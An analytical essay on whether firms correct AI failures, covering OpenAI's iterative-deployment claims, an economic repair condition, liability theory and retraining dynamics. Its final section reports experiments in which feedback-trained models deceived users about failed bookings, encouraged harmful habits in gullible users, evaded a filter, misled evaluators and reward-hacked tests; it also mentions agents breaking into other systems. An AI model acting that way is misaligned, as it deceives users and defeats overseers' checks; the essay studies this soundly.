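# Deployer Incentives and Whether AI Failures Get Corrected

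## What it takes for an AI failure to be corrected

Companies use AI systems to answer customers, rank posts, screen job applicants and drive cars, and these systems sometimes fail. Here, a failure is behaviour that harms people or defeats the purpose for which a company offered the system. A company corrects a failure when it changes the system so that the behaviour stops or becomes clearly rarer. If it apologises and promises to do better but changes nothing, it has not corrected the failure.

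AI has no corps of investigators like aviation's, and for most AI failures the firm that runs the system decides whether to look into what went wrong and whether to do anything about it. Many people nonetheless expect AI in use to get steadily safer as people notice its failures and firms fix them, and aviation is their usual model. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes how specialist teams investigate aircraft accidents and publish detailed records, from which the whole industry learns. Flying has become much safer over the decades, and many people give those records much of the credit.

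### The case for iterative deployment

Since at least 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has argued for learning from failures that occur in use. It calls this "iterative deployment", which means releasing AI systems step by step, learning from how people use them, and improving the safeguards in response.

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) gives an early version of the argument. It says that a company cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model, however long it studies the model before release. OpenAI therefore releases a system to a gradually widening group and makes "continuous improvements based on the lessons we learn". Since customers reach the models through OpenAI's own services, the company can watch for misuse and act on it. OpenAI reported that GPT-4, then its latest model, was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content, and that answers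 ChatGPT users had flagged as wrong were a main source of data for the improvement. The figure compares two different models, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the users' flags. Wrong answers are also an easy case, since users can often spot them and do not want them.

Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* stated the underlying assumption that AI improves gradually. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is "to learn from the current system", and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". The document contrasts this with a sudden jump to very powerful AI, in which case today's systems would mainly be practice and developers should handle them more cautiously than their abilities seem to require.

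Whether a failure gets corrected depends a lot on how closely the next system resembles the current one. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports that Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thinks learning from each release works best when a company releases very often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from earlier ones. OpenAI partly agrees. It calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and it foresees models so risky that it might test them only in controlled settings or restrict them to trusted users.

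The history of iterative deployment is also disputed. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, and then released it in stages. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), writes in *Our principles* that this worry was misplaced in retrospect but led the company to iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in the GPT-2 decisions, objected to an earlier version of this account in the 2025 post. According to Nolan, Brundage holds that the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each stage. His larger worry was that a company that sees its caution over GPT-2 as a mistake will want overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it acts, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". Two companies could therefore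 both say that they deploy iteratively, while one stops to check for problems after every release and the other continues until somebody proves harm. Failures would last longer at the second company.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) gives the company's most detailed worked example of correcting a failure. OpenAI reports that it tested a model designed to work alone for long periods, at first only in limited use among its own staff. The model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model further, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The company argues that the episode supports iterative deployment because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything.

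Altman used the same reasoning in November 2026 about more serious incidents, in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into other organisations' systems. He described the incidents as lessons and said that facing reality is the only known way to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the New York Times. At the same event, he said of the race between AI companies that "more caution, not less caution, is warranted" (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*).

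The company has also begun to limit how much it leaves to learning after release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run (training by reward) on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that they have enough safeguards before they pass each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance.

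Together, these statements amount to a promise that use will reveal failures, that the company will deal with them, and that the lessons will carry over to later systems. They do not include a promise that nobody will get hurt in the meantime. *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the world "should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Such harm is easier to accept if it does lead to corrections.

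The statements mostly leave out motive. OpenAI describes correction as a matter of learning, but a firm can fully understand a failure and still have little reason to fix it. The company is aware that competition works against correction. In 2023 it wanted AI governed globally "so no one cuts corners to get ahead", and in an account Constantin quotes, it said that pausing the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost".

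### Six steps from harm to correction

"Failures get noticed and fixed" covers a chain of separate events, and the chain can break at any of them.

1. **Someone notices the harm.** A traveller who misses a train because a chatbot gave the wrong time knows it at once. A job applicant whom a screening program wrongly rejects sees only a rejection.
2. **Someone traces it to the system.** This is attribution: linking the harm to a particular system and to the organisation responsible for it. The rejected applicant may not know that a program read the application at all.
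3. **The deployer bears a cost.** Customers leave, a court awards damages, or newspapers run the story. If the whole cost falls on other people, it is what economists call an externality, and the firm can ignore it. Staff sometimes fix such failures anyway because they care about the people affected, but nobody can count on that when the fix is expensive. (The repair condition, an inequality, states when fixing pays.)
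4. **A fix exists.** For some failures nobody has a reliable remedy. OpenAI notes that safety is often harder to measure than, say, skill at mathematics, and so harder to train for.
5. **Someone makes the fix and checks it.** Checking is awkward with AI because the same model can behave differently on the same task. When OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, it could not be sure that the model would try the same thing again.
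6. **Other firms adopt it.** Without this step one product gets safer and its competitors go on failing in the same way.

A failure is corrected only if every step succeeds, so most failures can go uncorrected even when each step usually works. Suppose each of the six steps succeeds 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones have. Then about 33% of failures would make it through the first five steps, and only about 26% would make it through all six and be corrected. The 80% figure is hypothetical, and real steps will differ greatly from one another.

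An invented example passes all six. A hotel-booking site runs an AI assistant that sometimes confirms rooms the hotel does not have. Guests find out at the front desk with the assistant's confirmation on their phones, so it takes minutes to notice the failure and trace it to the assistant. The site has to pay for other rooms, and several hotels threaten to leave it. Its engineers change the assistant so that it can send a confirmation only after the hotel's reservation system returns a booking number. They rerun a thousand old conversations and find no false confirmations. The hotels then demand the same safeguard from every other booking site, and those sites adopt it.

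Now suppose that the same assistant, which the site advertises as finding "the best room for you", favours hotels that pay the site a higher commission. A consumer group compares its suggestions with the full listings, finds that guests pay about nine euros a night too much, and shows that the assistant's ranking is the reason. The group has noticed the harm and traced it, but few guests read the study, bookings hold up, and the site earns more from each one, so the chain stops at the third step. The fix is simpler than the one for false confirmations, since the engineers would only have to take commission out of the ranking, but nobody at the site has a reason to ask them to do it.

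Companies tend to write their incident procedures on the assumption that they will want to act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides the handling of serious safety incidents into detection and triage, then investigation, mitigation and response, and finally external reporting. These stages cover noticing, tracing and fixing a failure, and the reporting may help other firms learn from it. No stage deals with the cost of correction, which is unsurprising in a procedure. *Deployment corrections* (2023), an earlier framework for incidents with frontier models, likewise concerns contingency plans for when the precautions taken before release fall short. Such plans make a firm better able to correct a failure, and they help most when the firm already wants to correct it.

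### Developers and deployers, patches and repairs

The organisation that builds an AI system is often, but not always, the one that puts it to use. Richards and colleagues use the definitions from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, in which a developer produces all or part of a system and a deployer is responsible for it once it is in real-world use. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly defines deployers as "organizations that serve models or AI-based applications to end users". OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. If a booking site rents its model from an AI company, the site is the deployer and the AI company is the developer.

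An AI failure can harm a deployer that has no way to fix it. When a booking site's assistant makes mistakes, angry guests complain to the site. The site can rewrite the assistant's instructions, filter its answers, connect it to a reservation system or switch it off, but it usually cannot retrain the underlying model. If the problem is in the model, the site has to persuade the developer to fix it. The developer may have thousands of other customers and be little affected by this one's losses.

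Corrections can also be either patches, which block the reported instances but leave their cause in place, or repairs, which remove the cause. If the booking site had only stopped its assistant from confirming rooms at the three hotels that complained, that would have been a patch, and the assistant could still have given false confirmations for other hotels. Requiring a booking number is a repair because it stops the assistant from confirming a room without checking, which is what caused the false confirmations.

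OpenAI's changes to its long-running model include one that addresses a cause and one that is closer to a patch. The company found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long stretches of work, and it reports that training the model to remember them kept it following them for longer. The new monitor watches the whole course of the model's work and can pause the session and alert the user. It is broader than a typical patch, since it can catch misbehaviour that nobody has reported yet, but it leaves the model as inclined to misbehave as before. Patches are still useful because they are quick, and a firm that does not yet understand a failure may have nothing better to offer. They become a problem when they reduce complaints and the firm stops working on the cause.

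### Three measures of a correction

We can ask the same three questions about AI failures as different as a rude chatbot and a car crash.

The first measure is the time from public report to change. It starts at the public report because outsiders can date it, but this makes firms that knew earlier look faster than they were. A company that ignores internal complaints for a year, then acts within a week of the first newspaper story, is recorded as taking seven days at most. The measure cannot be used when a company finds a failure itself and announces it only after the fix, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

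A deployer may respond to a failure by retraining the model, adding a filter, changing the product around the model, posting a warning or withdrawing the system. Often only the firm knows for certain which it did, and "we have made improvements" could describe any of these. Withdrawing the system ends its benefits along with the failure, so we learn little from it about whether anyone knows how to make the system safe.

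The last measure is whether the same kind of failure recurs, in the same system or in a competitor's. It is the best test of whether a firm made a repair or a patch, but also the slowest. OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access to the long-running model. That is encouraging, but several weeks is a short time, and the company was judging its own work. A lack of reported failures can also mean that people have stopped looking for them.

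### Why a list of famous fixes cannot settle the question

Well-known AI failures that firms fixed within days are poor evidence that failures usually get corrected. A failure has to be noticed before it can become well known, and a list of fixes leaves out every failure that nobody fixed. Suppose AI systems fail in a thousand different ways, people notice a hundred of these, and firms correct eighty. The correction rate is then 100% in a list of fixes, 80% in a study of all noticed failures, and 8% across all failures, or a little more if some unnoticed ones disappear by accident when a firm replaces its model.

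The gap matters more because the noticed failures are almost certainly not a random sample. A failure that embarrasses a firm in public is easy to notice, and the embarrassment also gives the firm a reason to fix it. The booking assistant's false confirmations would make the news long before its tendency to favor high-commission bookings did. Databases built from news reports inherit much of this bias, as Richards and colleagues acknowledge of the AI Incident Database.

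There is also a bias in the other direction, because firms quietly fix some failures before anyone outside hears of them, and those successes are missing too. OpenAI's July 2026 episode might have been one of them had the company not chosen to publish. Nobody knows how many such cases there are, and a firm's claim that there are many is weak evidence. Better evidence comes from people who look for failures without waiting for a complaint, as outside auditors do, or who obtain a firm's internal records and can see which failures it knew about and did not fix.

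## Economic theory: when fixing a failure pays the deployer

Suppose a firm knows that its AI system is failing and knows how to stop it. If the firm cares only about money, it will compare the cost of living with the failure to the cost of ending it. Five quantities enter the comparison:

- q is the chance that somebody notices the harm and traces it to the firm.
- D is what the firm loses if that happens, through damages, fines, bad press and departing customers.
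- S is what the firm loses anyway because the product works badly.
- R is the revenue that the failing behaviour brings in.
- C is the cost of the fix.

If the firm leaves the failure alone, it can expect to lose qD + S. If it fixes the failure, it gives up R and pays C. So fixing pays when

qD + S > R + C

This inequality is the repair condition. All the sums must cover the same period, say the next two years. They are the firm's own estimates, so a firm that wrongly thinks nobody will trace the harm behaves as if q were low.

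The condition covers the first four of the six steps from harm to correction. The term q covers noticing and tracing, D and S are the cost to the deployer, and C is effectively infinite if nobody knows a fix. The condition leaves out whether the fix works, whether competitors copy it, and any fix that staff make out of conscience.

### An abusive chatbot and a harmful feed

In the first of two invented cases, a retailer's customer-service chatbot starts insulting people. Customers post screenshots with the retailer's name on them, so the harm will almost certainly become public. Even if the story doesn't spread, the retailer loses some sales because the insults drive customers away. A few visitors come back because they find the insults entertaining, which brings in a little revenue.

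In the second case, a social network's feed shows some teenagers more of the posts that make them miserable, because they keep looking at them. The teenagers come back as often as before, so the network loses nothing from the failure and earns a good deal from the extra advertising. It is very hard to prove that the feed made any of them unhappy, but if somebody did, the network would lose five times as much as the retailer.

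| | Abusive chatbot | Harmful feed |
|---|---|---|
| q, chance of being noticed and traced | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| D, loss if that happens | $40m | $200m |
| S, loss in any case | $5m | $0 |
| R, revenue from the failure | $1m | $50m |
| C, cost of the fix | $3m | $5m |
| qD + S | $43m | $4m |
| R + C | $4m | $55m |
| Does fixing pay? | Yes | No |

The retailer fixes its chatbot. It would do so even if no outsider heard about the insults, because the $5 million in lost sales alone exceeds the $4 million cost of the fix.

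The network leaves its feed as it is. Suppose the feed does $300 million of harm to the teenagers and their families. The network counts only whatever part of that harm might reach it through D. Even if we count the whole $50 million of revenue as a real benefit to somebody, fixing the feed would leave society $245 million better off and the network $51 million worse off.

The network would fix the feed only if 200q were greater than 55, so q would have to exceed 0.275, almost fourteen times its present value. With q at 0.02, D would have to rise above $2.75 billion. If the fix were free, the network would still be comparing an expected loss of $4 million with $50 million in extra earnings from the feed. Even if the feed earned nothing extra, the $5 million fix would cost slightly more than the $4 million the network expects to lose.

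The firm may also be able to lower q without fixing the failure. Suppose q for the feed rose to 0.3. The network would then expect to lose $60 million by doing nothing, and would prefer the $55 million fix. But if it could push q down to 0.1, perhaps by cutting off outside researchers' access to its data, its expected loss would fall to $20 million. It would therefore do better to keep the researchers out than to fix the feed, as long as keeping them out cost less than $35 million.

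Similarly, a deployer may save more money with a patch than with a repair. Suppose the retailer can buy a list of banned words for $0.5 million, which stops 95% of the insults and cuts its expected losses in proportion. It would still lose about $2.2 million from the remaining insults and about $1 million in revenue, bringing the total cost of the patch to roughly $3.6 million. The full repair costs $4 million, so the patch is the better deal even though it leaves the chatbot's underlying hostility unchanged.

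Nobody can estimate these numbers accurately for a real firm, and q is the hardest because we cannot count the failures that nobody noticed. It is also easy to make the condition fit any decision after the fact, for example by saying that D must have been large because the firm fixed the failure. To test the condition fairly, we would have to estimate the terms before finding out what the firm did. The condition is more useful for working out whether a change in the law, the market or the technology will make firms more or less likely to fix failures.

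### Liability and the chance of escaping it

The idea that a low q weakens a firm's incentive comes from the economics of accidents. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, considers a party that can spend an amount x on care. More care lowers p(x), the probability of an accident, and an accident does harm h. Society does best when the party minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But the party pays only if somebody sues, which happens with probability q, and it cannot pay more than its assets, y. So it minimises

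x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}

where min{h, y} is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Shavell proves that the party takes the right amount of care only if a lawsuit is certain and it can pay for the harm in full. Otherwise it takes too little.

Suppose a firm's activity has a 10% chance of doing $100 million of harm, and spending $2 million on extra care would reduce the chance to 5%. The extra care would prevent $5 million of expected harm, far more than it costs. But if victims sue only one time in four, the care saves the firm just $1.25 million in expected liability, so the firm does not spend the $2 million.

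To get from this formula to the repair condition, we treat a fix as a single step of care that costs C and ends the harm. The expected payment becomes qD, where D also includes losses outside court. The repair condition then adds two terms, S and R. In Shavell's model, a careless party gains only the money it saves on care. An AI deployer can also earn money from the failure itself, which makes R the bigger obstacle for the feed.

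Shavell gives two reasons why a harm might not lead to a lawsuit. It can be hard to trace to its source, or it can be spread over many people who each lose little. He had health and environmental risks in mind. Both reasons apply to the feed, and the second applies to the hotel-booking assistant that costs each guest about nine euros a night.

Courts could make up for a low q by raising D. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that courts should ordinarily award damages beyond the harm done if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. To make the expected payment equal the harm, a court must divide the harm by q. For the feed, that is $300 million divided by 0.02, or $15 billion, which many firms could not pay. Polinsky and Shavell also warn that when a corporation pays punitive damages, the cost often falls on its shareholders and customers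 without leading to greater punishment of the employees at fault. A product manager whose bonus depends on this year's revenue may not worry much about a verdict five years away.

Alternatively, a regulator can set a standard that firms must meet before anyone gets hurt. The chance of a lawsuit, q, then no longer matters, but the regulator has to set the standard without knowing how much risk each firm creates. In Shavell's model it sets a single standard, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Regulation works better than liability when q or the firms' assets are low enough, or when the firms are similar enough. When the incentive from liability is weakened but still fairly strong, using both works best, because all firms must meet the standard and the threat of lawsuits leads the riskier ones to exceed it.

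In a companion paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) adds administrative costs to the comparison and concludes that, broadly viewed, societies choose sensibly between liability and regulation, leaving typical accidents mainly to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. By that reasoning, the feed is a good candidate for regulation and the chatbot doesn't need it.

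However, Shavell assumes that firms obey the standard. A regulator can check fairly easily whether a factory has installed a chimney filter, but to check what a feed is promoting and why, it would need access to the ranking system and people who understand it. Without them, the regulator would have a low chance of catching a firm that breaks the rule, so the problem of a low q would return.

### Quality that buyers cannot see

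The S term depends on customers finding out that the product is bad. If they can't, they have no reason to leave, even when it harms them.

The classic account of hidden quality is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which uses second-hand cars as its example ("lemons" are bad ones). Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart and have to judge by the average. If the price is 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 will sell. The cars on offer then have an average quality of 0.5, which makes them worth 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers refuse to pay 1. If the price drops to 0.5, the better cars leave the market, the average falls to 0.25, and the remaining cars are worth 0.375 to a buyer. The same happens at every price,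 so no cars are sold.

The market for AI products has not collapsed like this, but the same paper describes a milder problem that is more relevant here. When buyers judge products by their average quality, a seller that improves its own product raises the average but keeps little of the benefit. Suppose ten firms of equal size sell AI tutors that parents cannot tell apart. One firm removes a flaw, which makes its tutor worth $10 a month more to each family. Parents see only that AI tutors are now worth $1 a month more on average, so the firm can charge about $1 more, and so can the nine competitors that did nothing. If the fix costs $2 a month per family, the firm loses money by making it.

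How far this applies depends on whether people can judge a product's quality by using it. Akerlof notes that owners form a good idea of a car's quality after having it for a while. Programmers likewise find out quickly whether an AI model's code runs, but a tenant who gets a confident, wrong answer about a lease may never discover the error. Hidden quality is therefore a much stronger reason to expect uncorrected failures in advice, screening and ranking than in uses where mistakes are plain to the user. Akerlof also points out that merchants can profit by identifying good products and guaranteeing them. A company that tested AI tutors and sold the results to parents could do something similar, if parents trusted it.

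Competition might still solve the problem, because users can compare one system's advice with another's. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives conditions under which it would. In its model, a user, Alice, talks to several AI systems whose makers each have aims that differ from hers. Suppose a single perfectly aligned model could lead Alice to the best decision, and some weighted average of the makers' aims matches her own. Then in any equilibrium, meaning any situation in which no maker gains by changing course alone, Alice does as well as she would with the perfectly aligned model. A second version reaches approximately the same result for a user who doesn't act strategically and reports honest estimates at each round of the conversation.

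The guarantee depends on the weighted average of the makers' aims. If one maker earns a commission on brand A and another loses the same amount whenever somebody buys it, their biases cancel and Alice can learn the truth by consulting both. But if every maker earns more when Alice spends longer online, every average of their aims contains that bias and the guarantee no longer applies. So competition can correct failures that pay one firm at another's expense, but we should expect it to help less when a failure pays the whole industry.

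### When the people harmed are not the customers

Externalities also weaken the repair condition. A landlord who buys a program to screen tenants may be happy with it even if it wrongly rejects good applicants. The applicants are not the program's customers and cannot switch to a different program, so S is close to zero no matter how visible the failure is to them. D may be low too.

Finance provides some evidence about D. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, measured how share prices responded to penalties for misconduct that British authorities announced between 2001 and January 2011. Of 341 cases, they kept 40 in which a listed company was involved, the news had not leaked, and the announcement gave the full amount to be paid. They subtracted fines and compensation from the fall in each company's value and treated the rest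 as damage to its reputation.

In the 26 cases where the firm had wronged its own customers or investors, its shares fell by an average of 2.62% over three days. Fines and compensation explain only about 0.31 percentage points of that, which leaves a reputational loss of 2.31%. In the other 14 cases the victims were third parties, for example when a bank had failed to guard against money laundering. Those firms' shares rose by 0.24%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, although the fines were slightly larger relative to the firms' value.

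Armour and colleagues studied mostly financial companies, and fourteen cases are too few to rule out a modest loss. But they report that most earlier research found the same pattern. This makes sense because a bank's customers have reason to worry when they learn that it cheats customers, but may not when they learn that it was careless about other people's crimes. In a column for VoxEU, they conclude that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are third parties. In AI, the equivalent would be to rely on reputation when a chatbot misleads its paying users, but much less when a screening program mistreats people who never chose it.

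Users can also stay with a product that makes them worse off. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked how much money a student would need to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. To encourage honest answers, they told students that they would later pick a random amount and offer it only to those who had asked for that much or less. TikTok users wanted $55 on average. The researchers then asked about switching TikTok off for all participating students at the university, including the person answering. Users were willing to pay an average of $24 for this. With non-users included, the average rose to $43.

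The main reason these reluctant users gave for staying was fear of missing out. Each student who uses TikTok makes staying off it worse for the others, so a student can wish the app did not exist and still open it every day. A company that watched only its usage figures would conclude that its users were happy, and its S in the repair condition would be close to zero.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Instagram users would have paid only $6 for the wider shutdown. In the money questions, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the app, but only 33% said in a survey that they would prefer to live in a world without it. The students were valuing whole platforms, so the experiment did not measure what they would pay to fix one fault in a feed. Bursztyn and colleagues found nothing similar for a maps app, with just 5% of respondents saying they would prefer a world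 without it. The trap requires a product whose use by some people puts pressure on others, and many AI tools do not create that pressure.

### Self-driving cars and social media

The optimistic view is that most AI failures will resemble the chatbot's. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly and to follow the pattern of earlier technologies. They think market forces will often give firms enough reason to prevent accidents, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and that regulation should cover the cases where market forces fall short.

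Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that markets do not always prevent poor safety. They point to races to the bottom on safety in garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. Companies could push the costs of poor safety onto other people, and customers and workers could not easily judge the dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such races end once regulation makes companies bear those costs.

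Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of the incentives working is self-driving cars, where they compare four companies. Waymo was cautious, had the best safety outcomes and became the market leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse outcomes and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla was also aggressive, and faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny whose eventual cost was still unknown. Market success therefore went with safety, and Narayanan and Kapoor write, "We think that these correlations are causal."

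A correlation across four companies cannot establish that on its own. Even in the best case, where we could rank all four by safety and by success and the two rankings matched exactly, the match would happen by luck about 4% of the time, since four companies can finish in 24 different orders. But Tesla's result was still open, and with three companies a perfect match happens by luck one time in six. The results also influence the judgements of safety, since a company that has closed after a bad crash tends to look reckless in hindsight. Waymo also had an early start and a very rich parent, Google's owner Alphabet, which could explain both its patience and its lead.

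The details of each case are better evidence than the correlation. Narayanan and Kapoor say that losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo, and that safety contributed to Uber's failure. If so, both firms lost ground partly because of poor safety. But regulators revoked Cruise's licence. Narayanan and Kapoor call the role of regulation "small but helpful", while also describing the threat of revocation as an ever-present check on the companies. I think that threat matters more than "small" suggests. A regulator that can take a company off the road makes D enormous, and other firms will take notice even if it uses that power only occasionally. These cases support the claim that safety pays when crashes are visible and a regulator can shut a company down. They are much weaker evidence that customers alone would have produced the same result.

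Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media. Critics blame recommendation algorithms for many social ills, yet TikTok's success pushed competitors to rely on them more, and regulators were slow to act. They give two reasons for the difference. The harm from a crash is relatively easy to trace to the product and damages the company's reputation at once, whereas research on the harms of social media remains contested. Society has also had more than a century to develop expectations about transport safety. In the early decades of the car, people did not regard safety as the manufacturer's responsibility.

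Both explanations fit the repair condition, because traceable harm raises q and settled standards raise D. But the two industries also differ in R. A car company earns little or nothing from the behaviour that causes a crash, while a company that runs a feed can earn a lot from the behaviour that causes harm. With only two industries, we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from attribution and how much from revenue. If attribution is the main problem, policies that improve research and access to data could help a lot. If the main problem is revenue, firms may keep a harmful feature even after everyone knows what it does.

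Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to be more like transport and others more like social media, and they want governments to gather early evidence about which is which. A single product can also have both kinds of use. A chatbot that invents a refund policy creates a dispute the customer can document, while one that slowly makes a lonely user more dependent on it may leave nothing a court or newspaper could cite as evidence.

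### When everyone wants the fix

In the cases so far, the firm and the people harmed want different things. Failures can persist even when their interests align, because the data the firm learns from may not contain the failure.

Developers often retrain AI systems on records of how people used earlier versions. *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, a paper by Banihashem, Collina and colleagues for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, studies a simplified mathematical model of this process in the easy case, where the AI and its users have aligned incentives. Three things still get in the way: users adapt their behaviour to the system they have, a prompt does not fully reveal what its writer wants, and developers retrain "greedily", choosing what looks best on the data so far without trying alternatives.

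Suppose a tax assistant answers questions about salaries well but questions about rental income badly. Landlords try it, get poor answers and stop asking. The next version learns from thousands of conversations about salaries and hardly any about rental income, so its answers to landlords stay poor. The company would gladly fix the problem, but it sees fewer complaints about rental income and may take this for progress.

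Banihashem and colleagues find two kinds of failure. In the first, the system explores too little and settles at an outcome worse than the best one available. This happens with positive, though possibly very small, probability in every version of the problem that their model covers. In the second, which affects only some versions, retraining leaves the system worse than it was at the start. We can't estimate from a simplified model how often real products get stuck, but the result does show that shared interests and repeated retraining do not guarantee a good outcome.

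In an earlier theoretical paper, *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, Kabra and Patel (2024) study settings where releasing a model changes the data collected afterwards, as when borrowers alter their applications to suit a bank's scoring system. They prove that simple retraining can settle on an inferior model even when these changes are simple, and that the problem gets worse when each round of retraining has only a limited sample. The problem is easy to fix in their setting, because adding regularisation, a mathematical penalty that restrains how the model fits the data, leads to the best model.

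That fix may not work for the tax assistant, because the landlords have stopped using it. Its developer would have to seek them out or test the assistant on rental questions that nobody is currently asking. Either would cost money, and the company would see little in its usage data to suggest that the expense was worthwhile.

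## Experiments: what happens when AI is trained for approval, sales or engagement

The landlords who gave up on the tax assistant left almost no trace in its data. In other cases, users stay and the failure appears in the data, but as a success. Firms learn from ratings, purchases and time spent, but people often rate or buy before they find out what went wrong. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether using these signals helps firms detect failures or leads firms to reward them.

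### How a hidden failure earns a good rating

Developers train chatbots partly on human feedback. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers with high predicted ratings. A firm can also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users of its own product give for free.

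Suppose a travel assistant tries to book a flight and the booking system returns an error, which the user cannot see. Over thousands of such conversations, most of the assistant's answers report the error, but a few claim that the booking went through. Users who hear about the error are annoyed, and many press thumbs down, while those told they have a seat press thumbs up. Training on these ratings makes the next version give the false answer more often and get more approval. The misled users learn the truth at the airport, weeks after their ratings entered the training data.

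A little arithmetic shows how many users would have to catch the false answer in time. Let d be the chance that a user discovers it before rating the conversation. Suppose users approve of 90% of the confirmations they believe, none of those they know to be false, and 30% of honest error messages. A false confirmation then wins approval with probability 0.9(1 − d), and training favours it over honesty whenever

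0.9(1 − d) > 0.3

which is true for any d below two-thirds. Even if half the users caught the false answer on the spot, it would still get 45% approval against 30% for the truth. These percentages are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever people like good news. Passengers who complain later may still cost the firm money, which gives it a reason to fix the assistant. Meanwhile, its training data push the other way.

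In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, using other language models to play the users and give the ratings. Within a few rounds of training, the model, acting as a travel assistant, was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

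The same thing happened in simulated therapy, where some users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of these users gullible enough to reward it. The model learned to recognise them from details in their background and encouraged their habits, while giving sound advice to nearly everyone else. It scored the same as before training on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests). A firm that checked only average ratings and standard tests would have found nothing wrong.

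Two attempts to prevent the problem worked poorly. When Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, the model in the therapy setting remained harmful, even when these examples made up to three-quarters of the data. They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it classified as harmful before each round of training. This stopped the travel assistant's false confirmations, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was worse at detecting. The filter did not remove the underlying incentive, because the assistant still got better ratings when users were not told about the error.

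No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble. They call one setting unrealistic because its users always enjoyed a harmful activity when they first took it up. The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce targeted deception, but it does not estimate how often commercial products do this.

### Convincing people without being right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training for approval fools real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write computer programs. They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer. They also hired 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators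 did not know whether an answer or program came from the model before or after RLHF, and earned more for judging correctly.

Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model, one with ratings from people doing the same reading task and one with general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots.

| | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training |
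|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task ratings | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, against 540), so they were not getting lazy. The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but tended to pass the few simple tests the evaluators wrote. One such program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. This is an early case of reward hacking (getting credit for passing a check without doing the task), which later coding agents have also done.

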